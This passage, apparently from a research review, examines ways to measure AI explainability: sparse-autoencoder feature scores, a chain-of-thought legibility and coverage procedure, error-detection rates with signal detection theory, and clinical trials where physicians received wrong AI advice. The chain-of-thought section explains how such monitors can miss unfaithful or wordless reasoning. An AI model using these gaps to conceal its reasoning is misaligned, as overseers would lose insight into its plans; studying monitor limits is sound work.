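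Some measures avoid this problem. *SAEBench* (2025) found only slightly higher description scores for a trained model than for a random one, but a clear difference on most tests that used labeled examples, such as whether features could identify a known concept. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features with labeled concepts in photographs, and one of its scores drops to nearly zero when the autoencoder is untrained or its activations are random. But these tests need labels, which require some of the work that automation was meant to avoid.

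The way researchers look for features matters too. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) used a method without an autoencoder, and its random networks scored 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* suggests another check, training the autoencoder several times to see whether the same features come back, and they did not on the random version of GPT-2.

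Human judges would not necessarily solve the problem. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues with BERT, an older language model. People looked at the sentences that produced the highest values for one of the numbers in BERT's output and said whether they saw a pattern. They saw one in 80% of cases, compared with 82% when the researchers used random combinations of the numbers and 14% when they chose sentences at random. The patterns may have been real, but finding one was not evidence that the researchers had picked out a meaningful part of the model.

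A description can also be accurate without helping anyone predict what the model will do. Karvonen and colleagues let their predictors look up descriptions of the features that were active at chosen points in a conversation. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 from the conversation alone and 0.812 with the descriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.746.

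One of their examples, which used a different tool that describes the model's activity in sentences, shows how this can happen. A user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated function. The tool's descriptions mentioned famous streamers but not the default setting, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

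### Scoring a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Developers want this text to be readable, partly so they can notice if a model is planning something harmful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two scores for chains of thought. Legibility measures whether the person who asked the question could follow the reasoning. Coverage measures whether the text contains all the reasoning that person would need to reach the same answer.

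The procedure is simple enough for a developer to run before each release.

1. Give the model difficult problems. On easy ones, it may not need to write out its reasoning, and the text could be a justification it made up afterward.
2. Keep only the problems it answers correctly, because a model that is out of its depth may write confused text for that reason alone.
3. Have another language model, the grader, rate each piece of reasoning from 0 to 4 for legibility and from 0 to 4 for coverage.
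4. Average each set of ratings and divide by four to get a percentage.

The grader's instructions include examples for a right triangle with short sides of 3 and 4. The question is in English, and the model correctly answers that the longest side is 5.

| Reasoning | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 0 | 0 |
| Full calculation using the Pythagorean theorem | 4 | 4 |
| Full reasoning, but in German | 0 | 4 |
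| All the arithmetic, without mentioning the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only the last step, the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| A daydream about clouds shaped like the numbers | 2 | 2 |
| Full calculation, then a switch to a false theorem and a different result | 4 | 4 |

The last example gets full marks because a reader can find everything needed to reach 5, even though the text ends with an argument for 2.92. Neither score measures faithfulness, so a clear and complete derivation can get 4 on both even if the model reached its answer another way.

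Emmons and colleagues tested five models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. Because these scores are so close to the maximum, they are more useful for detecting a sudden drop than for choosing between models.

#### How well the grader has been checked

The researchers wrote several versions of a solution to a chemistry problem, some with nonsense added and some with steps missing. They decided what score each version should get and revised the grader's instructions until its ratings matched those scores, so the final agreement is not an independent test of the grader.

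Emmons and colleagues then automatically damaged real examples of reasoning. When they put the text into code or an invented language, legibility fell to between 0% and 50%. When they removed steps, coverage fell, while legibility often stayed high. These results show that the grader detects obvious damage, but not that people can follow the undamaged text. Emmons and colleagues do not report a comparison with a group of human readers.

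A capable grader might fill in a missing step without noticing the gap and award full coverage to reasoning that an ordinary user couldn't follow. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the grader's abilities implicitly determine which steps a model can skip. When they replaced their main grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3's legibility score fell from 97.3% to 93.6%, while the other models' scores changed less. A gap of three or four points between two products could therefore come from using different graders.

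*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an average legibility score from a grader calibrated against human ratings, and report it across different types of task. It also notes that developers currently define legibility in different ways. Calibration would be an improvement, but people can rate a text as clear and still misunderstand it. A stricter check, suggested by the definition of coverage, would be to delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and see whether people can work it out from the rest.

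Even a well-calibrated legibility score measures only what the model writes down. Emmons and colleagues warn that readable reasoning could disappear if developers change how they train models or adopt designs that let a model reason without producing words. Legibility could then stay near 100% while the text reflected less and less of how the model reached its answers. The first step of the procedure, giving a model hard problems, would also no longer ensure that it wrote out the reasoning it used.

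## How to calculate an error-detection rate

A hospital that uses an AI tool to read X-rays needs its physicians to catch the tool's mistakes, even if they can't predict its outputs or judge its reasoning. Researchers can test this directly by showing people some wrong outputs. The error-detection rate is the number of wrong outputs that people reject or correct, divided by the total number of wrong outputs they saw.

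As with a simulation test, researchers also need results from people who haven't seen the explanation, because people catch some mistakes using their own knowledge.

### The acceptance table

Each piece of advice in such an experiment belongs in one of four cells.

| | Person accepts it | Person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | Correct acceptance | Mistaken rejection |
| Advice is wrong | Missed error | Caught error |

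The error-detection rate uses only the bottom row, so people can get a perfect score without any skill. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that makes ten yes-or-no recommendations and gets seven right. Someone who rejects all ten catches all three errors, for an error-detection rate of 100%, but is right only 30% of the time, while someone who accepts all ten catches none and is right 70% of the time.

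If physicians reject 90% of the X-ray tool's wrong outputs, the hospital also needs to know what percentage of the correct ones they reject. If that is also 90%, they are ignoring the tool. A hospital that set a minimum error-detection rate would also have to set a minimum acceptance rate for correct outputs.

Counting how much advice people accept doesn't measure how well they detect errors. If seven of ten recommendations are correct, a person who accepts seven might choose exactly the correct ones and be right every time. Another might accept all three wrong ones and four correct ones, and be right only 40% of the time.

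### Separating discrimination from response bias

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, summarizes the table in two numbers. One measures discrimination, which is how well a person tells correct advice from wrong advice. The other measures response bias, which is the person's tendency to accept or reject advice whether or not it is correct.

The theory assumes that every piece of advice seems more or less convincing to a person. Correct advice is more convincing on average, but some wrong advice is more convincing than some correct advice. The person accepts any advice convincing enough to pass a threshold. A person who lowers the threshold accepts more correct advice and more wrong advice, but doesn't get better at telling them apart.

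Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply the usual formulas to AI advice:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of correct advice that people accept, and F is the share of wrong advice they accept. The error-detection rate is 1 − F. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

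Discrimination, d′, is zero when people accept correct and wrong advice equally often. Response bias, c, is negative when people tend to accept advice and positive when they tend to reject it. The formulas assume that correct and wrong advice vary equally in how convincing they are.

Here are three invented physicians.

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Error-detection rate | d′ | c |
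|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician A | 84% | 16% | 84% | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Physician B | 16% | 16% | 84% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Physician C | 93% | 31% | 69% | 2.0 | −0.5 |

Physicians A and B have the same error-detection rate, but B can't tell good advice from bad at all. Physician C tells them apart as well as A does and catches fewer errors only because C accepts advice more readily.

C may still have the better approach. Berger and colleagues show that a neutral bias works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, and that accepting more advice improves accuracy when the AI is better than the person. But the hospital might prefer A if a missed error does more harm than a mistaken rejection.

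*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly uses payoffs to distinguish what people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely from what they lose by failing to tell cases apart.

The formulas don't work for someone who accepts or rejects everything, because z(0%) and z(100%) are infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it to measure how well people can tell AI teammates from human ones.

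The correction can give misleading results when an experiment includes only a few errors. Someone who accepts all 16 pieces of advice, 12 correct and four wrong, gets corrected shares of 12.5/13 and 4.5/5. Their d′ is about 0.49, even though they did not distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. Using equal numbers of correct and wrong pieces of advice removes this problem, as does adding up the counts for many people before applying the formulas.

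### Asking for a judgment before the advice

If a radiologist sees pneumonia in an X-ray and the tool then flags it, the radiologist will accept the flag, but the tool has not influenced the decision. The acceptance table can't distinguish this case from one where the tool changed the radiologist's mind.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) have people judge each case alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. They count only cases where the first judgment and the advice differ and one of them is right. Each case then has one of four outcomes, depending on whether the advice was right and whether the final answer was right.

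| First judgment | Advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct self-reliance |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

They calculate one rate from each pair:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

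These rates can differ greatly from the ones in the acceptance table. For example, a radiologist might reach 70 of the tool's 100 correct answers without help and adopt ten of the other 30 after seeing the tool's output. The radiologist then accepts 80% of the correct advice but has a relative AI reliance of only 33% (10 of 30).

Both rates are necessary because an explanation can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that showed only important features, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation.

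Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows how easy it is to misread one rate alone. They asked 199 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. When the AI contradicted them, people who saw no explanations kept a right first answer 72% of the time and a wrong one 70% of the time. They mostly stuck with their first answer, whether or not it was right. The 72% is therefore weak evidence that people could recognize wrong advice to a high degree, which is how Schemmer and colleagues interpret it.

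When the AI highlighted the words that influenced it, people adopted 39% of the correct advice that contradicted them, up from 30%, and 31% of the wrong advice, up from 28%. The highlighting may have made people slightly better at telling correct advice from wrong advice, but the increase for correct advice was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

Schoeffer and colleagues point out that people asked for a first judgment may become attached to it, and that in many real jobs the advice is there from the start. To avoid these problems, a researcher can have a separate group judge the same cases without AI. Berger and colleagues used such groups to estimate how often people would have disagreed with the advice.

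### A worked example with used-car prices

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs and specifications, along with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three car experts decided the correct answers. The AI was right on 12 of the 16 listings, or 75%. Participants never found out whether their own answers were correct.

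The researchers divided participants equally among four displays. One showed only the AI's overall verdict. Another added a written explanation of that verdict. A third showed the overall verdict and two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one based on the specifications, without explanations. The fourth showed all three verdicts with a written explanation for each.

This table compares the plainest and richest displays. Mishra and colleagues report the percentages but not d′ or c, which are calculated from those percentages using the formulas.

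| | Plainest display | Richest display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (H) | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted (F) | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Error-detection rate (1 − F) | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| d′ | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| c | −0.31 | −0.56 |

Mishra and colleagues call the share of right decisions "appropriate reliance". The richest of the four displays scored highest on this measure, but people using it caught fewer of the AI's errors. The change in c explains most of this drop, because people accepted more advice, both correct and incorrect.

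Discrimination was poor with both displays and barely changed. If we treat every decision as independent, the margin of error for the change in d′ is about ±0.27, so the increase of 0.07 could easily be due to chance. The change in c, about −0.25 with a margin of ±0.13, is much clearer. These are rough figures for the whole group. When participants have different thresholds, the group's d′ can be lower than a typical member's, but each person received only four wrong pieces of advice, which is too few to calculate individual values reliably.

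You can also see the effect of response bias by calculating how someone who could not tell correct advice from incorrect advice would have done. Participants accepted 64.9% of all advice with the plainest display and 74.1% with the richest. Accepting those shares at random would have produced 57.5% and 62.1% correct decisions. So about 4.6 of the 5.1 points that the richest display gained are what you would expect if people had only accepted more advice. Accepting all advice would have produced even more correct decisions, at 75%.

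When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them seems to have made the AI more persuasive. Acceptance of correct advice rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, and the error-detection rate fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often in both situations, agreement was no reason to trust it more.

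Participants gave no first judgment and may have already agreed with much of the advice, so the negative values of c don't necessarily show that they were easily swayed. Berger and colleagues looked only at disagreements, in ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions. People adopted correct advice 34% of the time and resisted wrong advice 80% of the time. This gives a c of about 0.6, which indicates a strong preference for their own answers. Values of c are therefore comparable only between studies that count the same kinds of cases.

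### How the AI's accuracy changes the result

The share of right decisions depends on how often the AI is right, as well as on what people do. If p is the AI's accuracy on a yes-or-no task, then:

share of right decisions = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F)

Here is how the two displays would compare if the AI's accuracy were different but people still accepted the same shares of correct and wrong advice.

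| AI's accuracy | Plainest display | Richest display |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| 50% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| 25% | 49.8% | 45.9% |

The richest display is better when the AI is right more than about 47% of the time, and the plainest is better below that. A researcher could therefore reverse the ranking by including more wrong advice, without changing anyone's behavior.

A yes-or-no tool that is accurate overall could still be right only 25% of the time on a small group of cases, such as X-rays with a misleading hospital label. An explanation that makes physicians more likely to accept the tool's answers would then improve the hospital's average results but worsen results on those cases.

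Test cases also often include a higher proportion of AI errors than real cases do. In the hotel-review experiment, for example, the AI was 86% accurate, but participants saw a selection of reviews on which it was right half the time. If researchers report H and F separately, a hospital can put its own tool's accuracy into the formula. The result is only an estimate, because people may accept less advice once they learn that a tool is often wrong.

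### Noticing, rejecting and getting the right answer

Rejecting wrong advice guarantees the right answer on a yes-or-no question, but not when there are three or more options. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), people decided with an AI's help whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. If the AI suggests influenza for a patient with dengue, someone can reject the suggestion and still choose a cold.

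This person has caught the error if the researcher counts rejections, but not if they count right answers. Two studies can therefore report different error-detection rates for the same behavior. If the person's first judgment was also a cold, the case doesn't fit any of Schemmer and colleagues' four outcomes, because both the person and the AI were wrong.

When the answer is a number, people can partly reject the model's advice. In the apartment-pricing experiments, participants could lower the model's inflated price by a little or a lot. To calculate an error-detection rate from such data, a researcher has to decide how large a correction counts as detecting the error, preferably before seeing the results.

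Noticing an error is also different from rejecting the flag. A physician may reject a wrong flag without noticing the error, perhaps because they distrust the tool or never looked at its output. Another may suspect an error but accept the flag because they are in a hurry. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes judging the case and judging the advice as separate processes, and we can't tell from the final answer alone how either one went.

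Most studies don't collect the information needed to separate them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found that 16 reported how often final decisions were right. They note that the traditional measures, which compare only the advice with the final decision, don't show whether people identified the AI's error.

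Researchers could ask people after each case whether they thought the advice was wrong, and why. One physician might answer that the tool had reacted to the label in the corner of the image, and another that the lungs looked clear. Both correctly rejected the flag, but only the first physician's answer shows any understanding of the tool. Asking the question may make people look harder for errors in later cases, so researchers would also need a comparison group that is never asked.

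## What happened when physicians were shown wrong AI advice

The error-detection rate doesn't show why a physician rejected a wrong flag, but there is a three-step argument for using it as an explainability score.

1. Explanations help physicians understand why a tool gives its outputs.
2. Physicians who understand this notice more of the wrong outputs and reject them.
3. The share of wrong outputs that physicians reject therefore measures the tool's explainability.

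If the first two steps are right, physicians who see explanations will catch more errors than those who don't. Researchers have tested this by deliberately giving physicians wrong advice. The third step is an inference from an effect to one possible cause, so it fails if physicians also catch more errors for reasons unrelated to understanding the tool.

### Wrong advice with and without explanations

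In 2022 and early 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI, three with predictions from a standard AI model and three with predictions from a systematically biased model. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

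The Hospitalist reports that Jabbour and colleagues, who ran the experiment, measured accuracy as correct diagnoses divided by total assessments. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. This table shows how many percentage points it rose or fell with AI.

| | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

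The biased model lowered physicians' accuracy both with and without explanations. Explanations reduced this loss by an estimated 2.3 points before rounding (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have had no effect or prevented more than half of the loss. With the standard model, accuracy was 1.5 points higher when physicians saw explanations. If explanations worked by exposing errors, they should have helped much more with the biased model, which made systematic errors, but there is no clear sign that they did.

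A defender of the score could accept this result. In Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says much work remains to develop explanations that clinicians can understand. If these explanations taught clinicians nothing about the model, we would expect them not to catch more errors, and a low score would be correct. An explanation that clearly changes what physicians do is a harder test for the argument.

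Another 2022 experiment tested similar explanations with 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician diagnosed eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI tool called ChestAId, which was right about six and wrong about two. One group saw boxes drawn around the suspicious parts of the image, and the other saw the patient's X-ray next to a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. Physicians could accept, edit or discard the advice. The table shows how often their final diagnosis was right.

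| | Boxes | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was wrong, physicians reached the right diagnosis only about a quarter of the time, and the small difference between the two kinds of explanation could easily be chance. The boxes clearly helped more when the advice was correct. They would have scored slightly lower on error-detection rate, even though physicians using them were right more often overall (75.7% of diagnoses versus 70.7%).

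Physicians spent about 19 seconds on advice with boxes and 23 seconds on advice with a typical example. They also agreed more quickly when the advice had boxes, whether it was correct or wrong. Quick agreement could be a sign of a good explanation when the advice is correct, but with wrong advice it suggests that the boxes made the advice more persuasive without helping physicians check it. Physicians' ratings of the advice's usefulness did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation, so a questionnaire alone would probably not have revealed these differences in speed.

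*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) included a group that saw no explanation, whereas everyone in the ChestAId experiment saw one of some kind. Ninety-two radiologists rated 15 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious each breast looked. The supposed AI suggested a rating for each of the 30 breasts and was wrong about eight, usually by one category. Some radiologists saw only the suggestion, some could also open a heatmap, and some could open both a heatmap and a chart of how features such as shape, density and the patient's age had contributed to the suggestion. Other groups could open both explanations but first watched a video that praised AI, criticized it or did both.

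Across all the groups, radiologists chose the correct category 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases that had one, but they looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. The seven groups averaged 13 radiologists each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

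### The evidence in favor of explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strongest results in favor of explanations. The researchers gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases from a medical journal's image quiz and asked them to type a diagnosis. A control group worked without AI. The other three groups saw advice from GPT-4 in different formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

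Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures only partly support this.

| | Single diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|
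| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed a correct diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Followed a correct diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

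Radiologists followed far fewer wrong diagnoses when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning than when it gave a list. But they detected about 70% of its errors with the reasoning, which was no better than the 69% to 75% detected by radiologists who saw little or no explanation. The reasoning group's advantage over the single-diagnosis group must therefore have come mostly from something other than detecting errors. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step, and radiologists were at least as willing to follow it when it was right.

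The groups also saw different errors. GPT-4 got four of the 20 cases wrong in the step-by-step format, five with a single diagnosis and seven with a list. Spitzer and colleagues still found a benefit from step-by-step reasoning after adjusting for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. The benefit was no longer significant when they compared only cases on which GPT-4 did equally well in every format. On those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with a list and 89.6% with a single diagnosis. This high accuracy suggests GPT-4 was right about most of these cases, so they provide little evidence about how well radiologists catch its errors.

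In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested an AI that classified skin lesions as melanomas or harmless moles. Its explanations, designed to match the way dermatologists think, used dermatologists' terms to name the visual features it had detected and outlined those features on the image. The 76 participants each diagnosed 16 lesions with the AI's answers alone, then diagnosed the same lesions at least two weeks later with explanations added. Their average accuracy, calculated with equal weight for melanomas and moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four people improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

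The improvement was statistically significant, but everyone saw the explanations second. Chanda and colleagues argue that physicians rarely remember medical images. That is reasonable, but participants may also have become more practiced or attentive. In the smaller, in-person part of the study, the 2.3-point gain among 25 dermatologists was not significant.

Part of the gain could also come from dermatologists trusting the AI more. The AI was more accurate than they were, at 86.5% on its main test set, so they could improve by agreeing with it more often. In the eye-tracking data, which cover 753 diagnoses in each phase, participants disagreed with the AI 109 times without explanations and 95 times with them. This small drop is consistent with explanations making people more likely to accept the AI's advice.

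An earlier experiment with a similar AI recorded what 109 physicians thought before they saw any advice. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024) published the counts in their *Reply to* Rosenbacke and colleagues, and readers can use them to calculate how the advice and its explanations changed physicians' accuracy.

| | AI was correct (1,212 diagnoses) | AI was wrong (296 diagnoses) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right before advice | 70% | 49% |
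| Physician right after advice with explanations | 82% | 34% |

The physicians detected 34% of the AI's errors. On the same lesions, they had been right 49% of the time without help, so the wrong advice did harm that the explanations did not prevent. They also rejected 18% of the correct advice. Overall, they still benefited from the AI because it was right much more often than it was wrong.

The counts also show one small advantage of explanations. In 359 cases, the AI was correct and the physician's first diagnosis was wrong. Physicians kept their wrong diagnosis in 170 of these cases when they saw the AI's answer alone, and in 160 when they also saw an explanation. Wies and colleagues count this as ten errors prevented. The difference is less than three percentage points and could be chance. Even if it is real, it would not affect the error-detection rate, which excludes cases where the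 AI was correct.

Reviews of this research report mixed results. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) describes an experiment in which clinicians with explanations did better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 51 studies and finds that explanations based on examples or medical concepts improved clinicians' decisions in several of them. Heatmaps and other attributions more often improved only clinicians' impressions. The review rates eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one study it covers, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's answers and 88.5% with both answers and explanations, so most of the improvement came from the answers.

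Explanations therefore seem to help physicians in some settings, most clearly when the advice is correct. The evidence that explanations help physicians catch errors in the advice is much weaker.

### Whether it matters what the explanation says

If physicians use an explanation to understand a tool, they should do worse when the explanation is nonsense. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, tested this with eight clinicians choosing insulin doses for hospital patients. In the main part of the study, the clinicians set doses for 40 cases without help, then with the AI's recommended dose, and then with the dose and an explanation of which measurements had raised or lowered it. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units without help, 1.01 with the recommendation,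 and 0.89 with the explanation added. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

For ten cases, He and colleagues replaced the real explanations with faulty ones without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the measurements and their effects, and experts checked that the resulting pairs were medically implausible. The explanations then helped less and in some cases did harm, especially for the four junior clinicians.

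This is evidence that clinicians read the explanations and responded to their content, but it is less clear whether they responded well. The researchers measured benefit with a score that combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. If a clinician sensibly lost confidence after reading a nonsensical explanation, the score would count that as harm, and it would not separate this case from one where the explanation misled a clinician into changing a good dose. The experiment also had only eight clinicians and ten cases, too few to support firm conclusions.

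The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment were less sensitive to the content of explanations. When the AI gave step-by-step reasoning, they followed 90.8% of its correct diagnoses if the reasoning was correct and 94.0% if it was wrong. Radiologists in the other two groups accepted correct diagnoses less often when the explanation was wrong. These comparisons involve different patients, so case difficulty may explain some of the pattern, but the researchers conclude that whether the explanation was correct had a limited effect.

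A more basic problem with the ChestAId and mammography experiments is that neither tool existed. Radiologists prepared the advice and drew the boxes and heatmaps by hand, so there was no model for participants to understand. When the advice was correct, the boxes still helped physicians more than typical examples did, perhaps because the boxes drew attention to a small abnormality. That kind of help teaches the physician about the patient, not about the tool.

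A box can also help a physician catch an error in this way. Suppose the X-ray tool flags pneumonia and draws a box around part of the right lung. The physician looks closely at that area, sees that the lung is normal and rejects the flag, but still doesn't know that the tool was reacting to the hospital's label. This is a problem for the third step of the argument, because the error-detection rate has risen without the physician understanding the tool any better.

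### What else changes how many errors physicians catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial that estimated its effect. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

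Physicians given the original recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the altered set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points for diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 points for the physicians' top choice of diagnosis. These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered the share of correct top choices by about 37 points in the other cases.

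The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the 37 points may reflect the loss of helpful advice rather than mistakes caused by wrong advice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) judges that the field's evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which cannot establish how large or lasting the effects are.

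#### Expertise

Physicians who know more about the task catch more AI errors, even without explanations. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category 19.8% of the time, the moderately experienced 24.8% and the most experienced 45.5%. A vendor could therefore more than double its tool's score by testing it on the most experienced radiologists instead of the least experienced.

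*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) is a particularly clear example because its nine readers looked at the same brain scans with and without AI. The table shows how often they rated a scan as unremarkable when the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there.

| Readers' experience | Without AI | With a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
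| Low | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 63.3% | 63.3% |

The three groups did about equally well on their own, and their results differed only with the false finding. Each percentage is based on 30 ratings, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience doesn't always protect people from wrong advice. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no significant difference in errors between radiologists with more and less experience of reading mammograms.

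In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 28 physicians to diagnose rare blood diseases, first alone, then with a language model's list of the ten most likely diagnoses, and finally with its reasoning. Less experienced physicians improved, but specialists did not. When the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, physicians often failed to improve or got worse, even though they could read the model's reasoning before giving their final answer.

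#### Warnings that explain nothing

Warnings about when to be suspicious can also help physicians deal with wrong advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and colored traffic light for each case. The researchers based the rating on the average of three language models from different families.

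The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers all six cases and the quality of the physicians' reasoning, so it doesn't measure how often they caught wrong advice. The result is still a serious problem for using physicians' performance with wrong advice as an explainability score. By that measure, the traffic light made ChatGPT more explainable, even though a red light only signals that a recommendation may be wrong and doesn't explain why ChatGPT made it.

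The warnings were still useful. A hospital that wants fewer missed errors might reasonably choose a traffic light over a heatmap, since the evidence for the traffic light is better, but it should not describe the improvement as greater understanding of the tool.

#### Attitudes, and the choice of errors

Physicians' attitudes to AI can also change the rate by shifting their response bias. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) reviews research on four possible influences: clinicians' attitudes to AI, their expertise, the AI's explainability and whether its advice was correct. Attitudes and correctness had the most consistent effects.

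Clinicians' reported trust in AI does not reliably predict how they will act. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations on average but accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall. The two groups differed in profession and task, so the comparison does not show that the tools' explainability caused the difference.

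The share of physicians who reach the right diagnosis despite wrong advice can depend as much on which errors a test includes as on who takes it. In the ChestAId experiment, when the tool mistook pneumonia in the upper right lung for fluid congestion, 53% of physicians still reached the right diagnosis. When it mistook a broken rib for a nodule in the lung, only 14% did. Physicians also had trouble identifying the rib fracture when the advice was correct, so part of the gap reflects the difficulty of the X-ray rather than the persuasiveness of the wrong advice.

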